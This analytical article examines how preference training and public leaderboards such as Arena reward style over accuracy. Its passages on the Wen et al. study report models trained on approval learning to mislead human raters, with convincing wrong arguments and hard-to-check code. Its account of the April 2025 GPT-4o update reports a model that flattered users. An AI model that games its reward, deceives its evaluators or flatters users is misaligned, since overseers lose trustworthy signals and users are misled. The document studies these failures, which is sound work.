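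By the same figures, the reward favored correction on most prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that optimizing these rewards makes a model more sycophantic overall. A public PPO-trained version of the second model was more sycophantic than the version before PPO, but its training may have used a different reward. The instructions for agreeing and correcting could also have affected the rewards by changing the tone or length of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for either. The experiment measured reward models, not raters, and other studies give mixed evidence on whether people prefer sycophantic answers. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis of preference data in which matching the user's beliefs made an answer more likely to win, but people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit chose the sycophantic version only about half the time.

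### When people approve more wrong answers

In principle, human evaluators could notice that a policy has exploited its reward model and rate it lower. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether they do, using tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

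Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model learned from 38,716 Arena comparisons or one learned from people's judgments of arguments on this task. For programming, they first observed that raters checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they set the reward to 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

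Other people then judged the answers without knowing whether each came from before or after training. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
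|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of right and wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than guessing.

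Raters' comments suggest that the answers became harder to fault after training. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and then the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with its claim. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence looked relevant. Its programs became harder to read, and raters had to rely more on their own tests. One program passed all four tests its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when rating the trained model's programs.

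For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters' approval of wrong answers increased much less than before. A developer choosing between the trained models by approval would have picked the less accurate one, as in the two-feature example.

### Disagreement over the experiment

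Chandna, Fluri and Carroll give the most detailed criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the question-answering model had received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two options and the argument's text.

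A policy in this position can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The supplied starting model picked option B 88.5% of the time, and in Chandna and colleagues' reruns, the trained models gave the same letter on about 98% of questions. The policy could still raise its reward by producing better arguments for whichever letter it chose.

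Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, this time using a newer model, Llama 3.1, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and having the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy remained near chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, so the result didn't meet their criterion for exploitation of the reward.

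Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They say that shortened inputs are common in training software and that smaller companies may be unable to afford long ones. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its results as a product of standard practice.

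The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but it doesn't invalidate the human measurements. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, in which readers could consult the passage and still approved many more wrong answers after training. Their criterion would also miss a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays near chance. The experiment is best understood as a test of what optimizing for approval does when the training signal contains almost no information about correctness. That can happen in practice if raters never check an answer against its source, but a developer who supplies the source to both models may see accuracy improve, as it did in the repeated experiment.

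The programming result has held up better so far. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the 384-token limit on answers may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues examined this task only lightly, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The reward and the raters shared a known weakness here, since both relied on a few simple tests.

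### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial release went wrong in a similar way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

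In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it said it trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers.

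Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also did well in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but their review didn't explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable test results and released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

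Within two days of the full release, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so thumbs ratings were both a reward in training and part of the release test. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to flattering answers, this would have pushed the model toward flattery and then improved its test results. The offline evaluations failed for a different reason, because none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Users could notice the bias even though the A/B metrics had missed it. Their feedback helped reveal the problem, but only after many more people had used the model.

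The episode doesn't establish that the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's use of newer data and of its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post compares versions trained with and without the new signal or reports figures from the A/B tests. Users also give thumbs ratings to one answer at a time, so the case is only indirect evidence about training on pairwise comparisons.

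OpenAI said afterward that it would treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and include sycophancy tests in its release checks. Early trials could repeat the original mistake if they mainly recorded whether volunteers liked the model. A sycophancy test can avoid that mistake by checking whether the model endorses a claim known to be false, regardless of what users think of the answer.

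## How models are tuned and selected for preference leaderboards

OpenAI ran its A/B tests on its own users, but a public leaderboard gives every developer a similar signal. A developer can train a model on the leaderboard's prompts or votes, give it a style that voters like, or enter many unreleased variants and publish the one that scores best. These methods overlap, because each extra variant brings the developer more prompts and its score helps show which style voters like.

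### Testing many variants and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its competitors. Arena, then called LMArena, also had a stake in the outcome. It disputed many of the study's findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

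Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased text models from Meta and 10 from Google on LMArena. Counting the vision leaderboard, Meta had 43. Reka, a startup, had one, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers called this an unstated policy that favored a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for pre-release tests in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine variants for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It did not deny that the scores of unreleased variants stay private, and said its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models.

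Picking the best of several scores raises the published score in two ways. Suppose the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of τ and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If both follow a normal distribution, then

expected lead of the best of N = m_N · √(τ² + σ²)

where the lead is over the average variant and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. A share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of the lead is luck, which disappears as new votes come in. The rest is a real advantage with Arena's voters, and it lasts.

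Much of the dispute over the size of this effect comes from different assumptions about τ and σ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants and, elsewhere, about 50 points for 20 variants. By the formula above, these gains correspond to combined spreads of 65 and 27 points. LMArena objected that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The paper now describes simulated battles scored with the Bradley-Terry model, so the smaller figure probably comes from a revision made after that objection.

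LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as more votes arrive. With 3,000 votes, a third of them ties, against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants should be about 12 points above their average by luck alone. The estimate therefore seems to assume that τ is zero, but developers normally test variants because they expect them to differ.

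Even 11 points can matter when models' scores are close. In the last week of November 2026, the text model in 30th place on Arena had 1,482 points and the one in 17th had 1,490, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of Arena's weekly rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Another 11 points would have put the 30th-place model above the 17th. However, gaps this small are usually within the margin of error, and the site treats such models as tied in its summary.

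Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena itself, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena objected that the paper had omitted the confidence intervals and that the identical copies' intervals overlapped. The paper now includes the intervals. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about one standard error, as expected from chance. The 38-point gap between the different versions is a little over two standard errors, which is modest evidence of a real difference.

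Neither test shows what Meta gained from 27 variants. The researchers had no access to the private scores, so they couldn't tell whether Meta had released its highest-scoring variant.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that LMArena permanently publish every variant's score and limit each developer to testing perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena's preliminary plans would instead let every developer test multiple variants. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes.

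New votes correct for a variant's lucky score but not for a taste that voters share, because the new votes come from the same public. In the two-feature model, a developer who selects variants by votes is selecting on q + w·s, so the winning variant may have more of the surface feature s rather than higher quality q. LMArena argued that any lasting boost must come from substantial improvements and that helping developers find their best models is good. That argument is sound to the extent that Arena's voters judge quality correctly.

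### Who receives the prompts

Arena's traffic also provides training data. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt sent to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models, although that data included the votes.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena replied that the share for open models was 40.9% and that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides disagreed more about which models to call open than about the data.

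Some of the inequality came from how often Arena showed each model. On each company's busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from Reka. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give users a better experience. Companies could also collect more prompts by entering more variants. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

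Past prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. The mix of prompts also changes, which gives an advantage to developers who know what users are asking now. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

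Changing prompts also make it harder to compare current models with retired ones, because a retired model's score reflects older prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model before the mix of tasks changed reordered the ranking. LMArena promised to mark retired models more clearly.

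### An experiment with Arena data

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to estimate how much this data could help. Each copy trained for about 1,300 steps on batches of 128 examples, and the copies differed only in how many examples came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data.

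The researchers tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check their performance on prompts unlike Arena's.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
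| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and nearly three-quarters of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data. If Arena's voters had made the same choices as GPT-4o, the full gain would have raised the model's Arena score by about 205 points. LMArena objected that voters might choose differently, since Arena-Hard is a fixed set of questions with an LLM judge and no human labels. The objection is fair if the result is treated as a gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that the two will agree about a model trained on Arena data.

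The MMLU results show that the improvement didn't extend to general knowledge, but they are weak evidence of harm, because accuracy fell by 2.1 points with some Arena data and by only 0.6 points with more. Fine-tuning on conversations usually adds little factual knowledge, so a model could have become better at explaining or writing without scoring higher on MMLU. A test on open-ended prompts from outside Arena would have been more informative.

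The models in this experiment learned from example answers rather than from records of which answer won, so the gain could have come from familiarity with the prompts or from the style or content of the answers. The evidence on training with the votes themselves is less encouraging. When Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model further on Arena votes, it became worse at telling correct answers from subtly wrong ones.

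### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of fitting a model's style to Arena is Meta's Llama 4, released on 5 April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for its Maverick model, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, not the version Meta released for download.

Arena responded on 8 April in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes in part. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the rules was not what Arena expected from developers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to rank the public version as well, and said it was updating its policies to reinforce its commitment to fair and reproducible evaluations.

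The experimental version's answers in those battles tended to be long, chatty and enthusiastic, with many emoji. The public version wrote shorter, plainer answers, and it ranked 32nd when Arena added it to the leaderboard a few days later.

The thirty-place gap between the two versions probably overstates the effect of style, since Meta may have changed more than the tone. The experimental version lost ground when Arena adjusted the ranking for sentiment, which suggests that tone contributed to its high score. Outside researchers couldn't use ordinary benchmarks to determine how much of the gap came from style because Meta had not released the experimental version's weights.

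The original score may have measured preference accurately, since voters chose the experimental version's answers often enough to put it in second place. The mistake was to treat that score as information about the downloadable model, and people noticed it because they could compare the two versions. If Meta had released the customized version instead, the score would have matched the product, but it would have been just as hard to separate the voters' taste for the model's style from its quality.

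### Training image models on Arena's votes

On 2 October 2026, Arena announced that it had trained image models using 5 million pairwise votes from its own site. Its method combines a reward based on human preference with rewards based on explicit rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The method raised FLUX.2-dev, a model with downloadable weights from Black Forest Labs, to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. It also moved Ideogram 4 above every open-source model on the public list.

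The training data was about as large as the data behind the text-to-image leaderboard of Arena (2026), which was based on 5,367,560 votes for 66 models on 3 June. Visitors to the same site cast the later votes that ranked the trained models. The same company collected the training votes, trained the models and ran the leaderboard that measured the improvement.

Shared blind spots are less of a problem for images than they would be for medical or legal answers. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card is usually the best judge of whether it is attractive. But a shared taste for bright colors or dramatic lighting could still influence votes on images that a user needs for another purpose. A voter may also overlook a misspelled sign or a missing object if the picture looks good overall.

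Rubrics can catch such faults by checking for them separately. How independent they are of voters' tastes depends on where the criteria come from. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Arena, argue that Bradley-Terry reward models for images are costly and opaque, and that handwritten rubrics may fail to reflect human preferences. In their alternative, AutoRubric-T2I, a model that can interpret images grades each one on many written criteria, and a regression keeps a small set that predicts people's choices well. Developers can read the resulting rubric and remove a criterion they disagree with, which is hard to do with an ordinary reward model. But if people overrate saturated colors, a criterion that rewards such colors will predict their choices and is likely to stay in the rubric.

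FLUX.2-dev's second place shows that a developer with enough of a leaderboard's votes can move an existing model close to the top, though it doesn't show how much the votes contributed and how much the rubrics did. In August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) had presented the same rank as the main news about a new model. That model scored 79 points more than its predecessor, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 61% against it.

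### Using a model's rank to grade its answers

A vote records which image won but not by how much. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arena as Offline Reward*, estimate that margin from the ranks of the models that produced the two images. Despite the title, they compute the ranking themselves from two public collections of image comparisons, Pick-a-Pic v2 and HPD v3, rather than taking it from the Arena site.

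Their method treats each model's ability as a normal distribution and each image as one draw from it. Let μ be the winner's average ability minus the loser's and σ the standard deviation of the difference between two draws. Once the winner is known, the expected difference in quality is

expected gap = μ + σ · φ(μ/σ) / Φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. Suppose each model's images have a standard deviation of 1, so that σ is 1.41. If the winning model is better by 2 units on average, the expected gap is 2.23. If the winning model is worse by 2 units, the vote was an upset and the expected gap is only 0.64.

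The gap then enters the DPO loss as a margin:

loss = −log sigmoid(implied reward gap − γ · expected gap)

Here γ sets the strength of the adjustment. The trained model has to separate the two images further when a strong model beat a weak one than when a weak model won narrowly. The method needs no reward model, and the researchers can calculate all the margins before training.

A shared bias can enter this calculation twice. If people favor glossy images, a model that makes them wins more comparisons and rises in the ranking. Its higher rank then gives its later wins larger margins, even when gloss did not affect the vote. The method assumes that a model's average success is a good guide to the quality of each of its images, which is less true when models have different strengths.

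Li and colleagues report a win rate of 79.0% over the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model. Their evaluation relied mostly on automatic measures, several trained on human preferences. One of these, PickScore, comes from the same project as the Pick-a-Pic data used for training. The gains are good evidence that the method learns the preferences in such data more efficiently, but they can't reveal an error that the data and the measures share.

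### Arena's business with the developers it ranks

Arena sells developers more detailed information about what its voters prefer. Its AI Evaluations service, launched in September 2025, uses feedback from the site's users to analyze a model's performance. Customers pay by usage, and annualized revenue more than tripled between December and June. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, told reporters that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, according to The Next Web. Those companies supply human judgments that developers use to improve models after their initial training, so he was placing Arena's evaluations in the market for training as well as measurement.

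The public ranking makes the service more valuable because a company that wants a better rank has good reason to pay for an analysis of its weaknesses. Developers often cite Arena in launch announcements, as Microsoft did. Arena has little direct competition. Yupp, the only other startup built on crowd comparisons of models, closed in March 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised the money in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

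Arena told investors and the public that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in actual use, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena depends on the companies it ranks, which is a reason for outside scrutiny, but there is no evidence here that customers can buy points. Because the models are anonymous during voting, selling points would be difficult without changing the data or the calculation, and Arena has published the software and some of the votes. Customers can still gain an advantage by learning sooner and in more detail what the voters like.

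Arena also uses votes to choose between finished models. In February 2026 it introduced Max, a router that uses more than 5 million votes to send each prompt to the model predicted to do best. If voters overrate a style on some kind of question, the router can send more users to models with that style even if no developer changes a model.

### What a higher rank is evidence of

A developer that trains on preferences wants people to prefer its model's answers, and a higher rank shows that it has succeeded with Arena's voters. The developer may also have made a better product, since many users want the same things as those voters. The rank is much weaker evidence that the model has improved in ways the voters didn't or couldn't judge.

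A rise in leaderboard rank is weaker evidence that a model is better overall when models that aren't better often rise too. Suppose, using invented percentages, that when nobody tunes models for the leaderboard, 80% of new versions that are better overall gain rank, compared with 20% of those that aren't. A rise then multiplies the odds that a version is better overall by four. If tuning on votes increases those percentages to 95% and 80%, a rise multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. A leaderboard can therefore be informative about models built without it and much less informative about models trained on its votes.

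A rise in Arena score is stronger evidence of improvement when the training reward came from a source other than Arena votes. In November 2026, Arena reported an experiment in which AI agents judged generated applications by operating them as a user would. Training with a reward based only on these interactions raised the model's Arena score by 50 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 57% over the starting model. The agents may share some of the voters' tastes, but they had to use the applications, so one that looked polished but had a broken button would be less likely to earn a high reward.

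## How style-controlled rankings work and what they can correct

Developers can raise a model's rank by giving it a style that voters like. Some leaderboard operators try to remove this effect with style control, which adds surface features such as length to the Bradley-Terry regression and estimates each model's score with those features held equal. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method on Arena in August 2024 to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than its reputation suggested.

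### Adding length and formatting to the regression

In Arena's ordinary regression, each vote is a row, X, that identifies the two models. Style control adds a second set of columns, Z, which describe how the two answers differ in style:

log-odds that the left-hand model wins = X·β + Z·γ

Here β holds one score per model, and γ holds one weight per style feature. The same weights apply to all models and prompts. The fit estimates β and γ together, but the ranking uses only β, which amounts to predicting how the models would do if every pair of answers matched in length and formatting.

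LMSYS chose four features: the number of tokens in an answer and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature it calculates

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap is 0.02 on this measure for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then normalizes each ratio so that the coefficients are comparable. The usual normalization divides by the standard deviation across all battles, so one unit is a typical difference between two answers.

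| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Coefficient with length alone or Markdown alone | Arena points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 3 |

With a coefficient of 0.249, each extra unit of length multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. Between otherwise equal models, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of votes, the same advantage as 43 extra points on Arena's scale. LMSYS doesn't convert this unit into a word count. If the standard deviation of the length ratio were 0.3, an answer one unit longer would be nearly twice as long as the other. The 400-word answer about bread dough would then be about 2.5 units longer than the 60-word one, and length alone would give it 65% of the votes.

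Comparing the two columns of coefficients helps to separate a preference for lists from a preference for length, which counts of winning and losing answers couldn't do. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. With length included, it fell to 0.031, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent effect of lists came from the length of the answers that had them. Bold text had the smallest coefficient of the four, although Zhang and colleagues found it was much more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

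These weights seem to have persisted after 2024. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

Suppose Model A beats Model B in 60% of votes and its answers are on average one unit longer. That win rate equals 0.405 log-odds, or 70 points. Length accounts for 0.249 of the log-odds, and subtracting it leaves 0.156, or 27 points. The regression therefore predicts that A would win 54% of votes if both models wrote answers of the same length.

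This separation is possible only because the relative length of two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. If it were the same on every prompt, it would be impossible to tell from any number of votes whether a model won because its answers were better or because they were longer. The estimate of γ therefore depends mostly on whether models win more often on prompts where their answers are longer than usual relative to the opponent's. Other differences in those prompts or answers can also affect the estimate.

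### How the 2024 ranking changed

The table shows the ranks of some models in August 2024 under different controls. Models can tie, so several share sixth place.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
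| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style control left first place unchanged but moved two small models well down the list. The changes were similar on the prompts LMSYS classed as hard, where GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

A model's rank depends on which features the regression treats as style. With the same votes, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 8th when the regression included only Markdown, but only to 14th when it included only length, even though length had the largest coefficient. This is probably because the Markdown coefficients include part of the effect of length when length is left out. The regression then raises the score of a model that uses little Markdown as if its answers were also short, whether or not they are.

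LMSYS's adjusted ranking is consistent with the models' reputations that prompted the work. This is mildly encouraging, but it isn't enough to validate the method, because the people who formed those reputations could also have been wrong.

### Emoji and tone

Length and Markdown leave out much of what people mean by style. On 22 April 2025, LMArena published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which extended the regression to emoji and tone. LMArena counted the emoji in each conversation and used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, to sort the chatbot's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. It instructed the model to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful the subject was.

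Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 100-point rating gap would produce the same 64% win rate. But these are raw results, and models that write cheerfully may also give better answers, so the 100 points can't be attributed to tone alone. In Arena's regression, a positive tone still had a strong positive effect even when Arena removed the formatting features.

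Voters preferred very negative answers to neutral ones 54% of the time and to mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to requests such as "Roast me", where the user asks for an insult. A harsh tone is part of a good answer to such prompts, so a regression that treats it as style removes credit the model has earned.

With emoji and tone added to the controls, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose. The experimental Maverick had remained popular with voters. It ranked ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in an example ranking LMArena published with its software, based on votes from April to July 2025 without style controls.

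### What Arena controls now

Arena first offered style control as an alternative to its ordinary ranking and later made it the default, probably between August 2024 and July 2025. Its public log of method changes, which starts in July 2025 according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has no entry for the switch. On 26 August 2025, Arena wrote that its search leaderboard would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" while it studied how style affects search answers. This exception makes sense only if style control was already the default elsewhere.

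In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti complained about missing data, comparing the text ranking on Arena's website with the style-controlled file in its public dataset, and an Arena employee updated the file. The top scores of November 2026, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,527, are therefore probably already adjusted for style.

The default still seems to adjust only for length and Markdown, not for emoji or tone. Arena said in April 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category. But the dataset it released that July lists only token and Markdown counts as style-control data, and the log of later changes has no entry for adding emoji or tone.

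Arena's public leaderboard history includes versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and document analysis, so readers can see how much the adjustment affects a given model. A model that ranks much higher without style control gets part of its popularity from answers that are longer or more heavily formatted than other models'. The code, image and video leaderboards have only one version each.

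In May 2026, Arena added two terms that apply to the same four leaderboards. One accounts for a model being in the left-hand position, and the other for it coming from the same company as the model that wrote the preceding conversation.

The correction for position is the easiest to defend. Being on the left can't make an answer better, so correcting for it doesn't remove any real difference in quality. The shared-company term is less clear-cut. LMArena had seen a related pattern in 2025, after redesigning its site to let users continue a conversation after voting. The site passes the winning answer to the next pair of models as context. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did worse in later votes than in first votes, but the drop from the first vote to the second was smaller when the preceding answer had come from a Gemini model.

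LMArena suggests that Gemini models perform better when the context contains other Gemini models' writing. But the comparison included only conversations in which a Gemini answer had just won, so the advantage may instead come from users who had already shown that they liked how Gemini writes. The new term can remove the advantage whichever explanation is right, which is enough for a ranking meant to measure models apart from their context.

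### SEAL Showdown

A different group of voters on another leaderboard showed similar tastes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on comparisons in Scale's chat application. While a user talks to one model, the application occasionally offers a second answer from another model and asks which is better. The user can decline before seeing either answer, and the models stay anonymous until the user chooses. Nearly 89% of the users had a college education, and about 60% had taken part in three comparisons or fewer.

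Scale's regression controls for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. It also controls for which side of the screen an answer appeared on and whether a model had been part of the ongoing conversation, two influences of the kind that Arena addressed in May 2026. Scale describes its style features as plain differences, not as proportions like Arena's. With plain differences, an extra 200 tokens counts the same whether the other answer has 50 tokens or 5,000.

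The longer answer usually won. The left-hand answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Like the 64% for cheerful answers on Arena, these figures are not adjusted for any real differences in quality between the answers.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
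| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Here the controls did change which model ranked first. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when the regression accounted for length. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth under the Markdown control alone, because its answers often arrived without Markdown. The missing formatting may reflect how Scale connected to the model more than how well the model writes, and Scale acknowledges that it could still distort the scores.

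Such coefficients are hard to interpret. For example, Scale found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggests that people associate a wait with a more thorough response. By contrast, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary economic analysis of Arena votes, found that voters liked reasoning models less than other models with the same benchmark scores. Caoui attributes this to the reasoning models' slowness. Neither study varied the waiting time on its own, so something else about slow models could explain either pattern.

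Controlling for loading time may also remove real differences in quality. A model that reasons before it answers takes longer, and the reasoning may improve the answer. A regression that attributes this improvement to the delay will undervalue the model. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh when Scale controlled for loading time alone. Scale's broader finding, that thinking models had no consistent advantage in everyday conversation, doesn't depend entirely on this choice. Even without controls, none of the three thinking versions of Claude outranked its ordinary version, though the gaps widened with all three controls. Thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts, but most users' prompts were easier.

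Scale also promises not to give outside parties the votes behind its ranking, or closely similar data collected in the previous 60 days. This makes it harder to tune a model directly on the leaderboard's votes. But Scale can still supply similar data older than 60 days, and tastes as stable as the ones LMArena measured would hardly change in that time.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The same idea had already been applied to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Its creators did not control for length at first, because the human judgments in their data showed similar biases. But once developers used the benchmark as a leaderboard, they could exploit its bias toward longer answers to a degree that people probably wouldn't reward.

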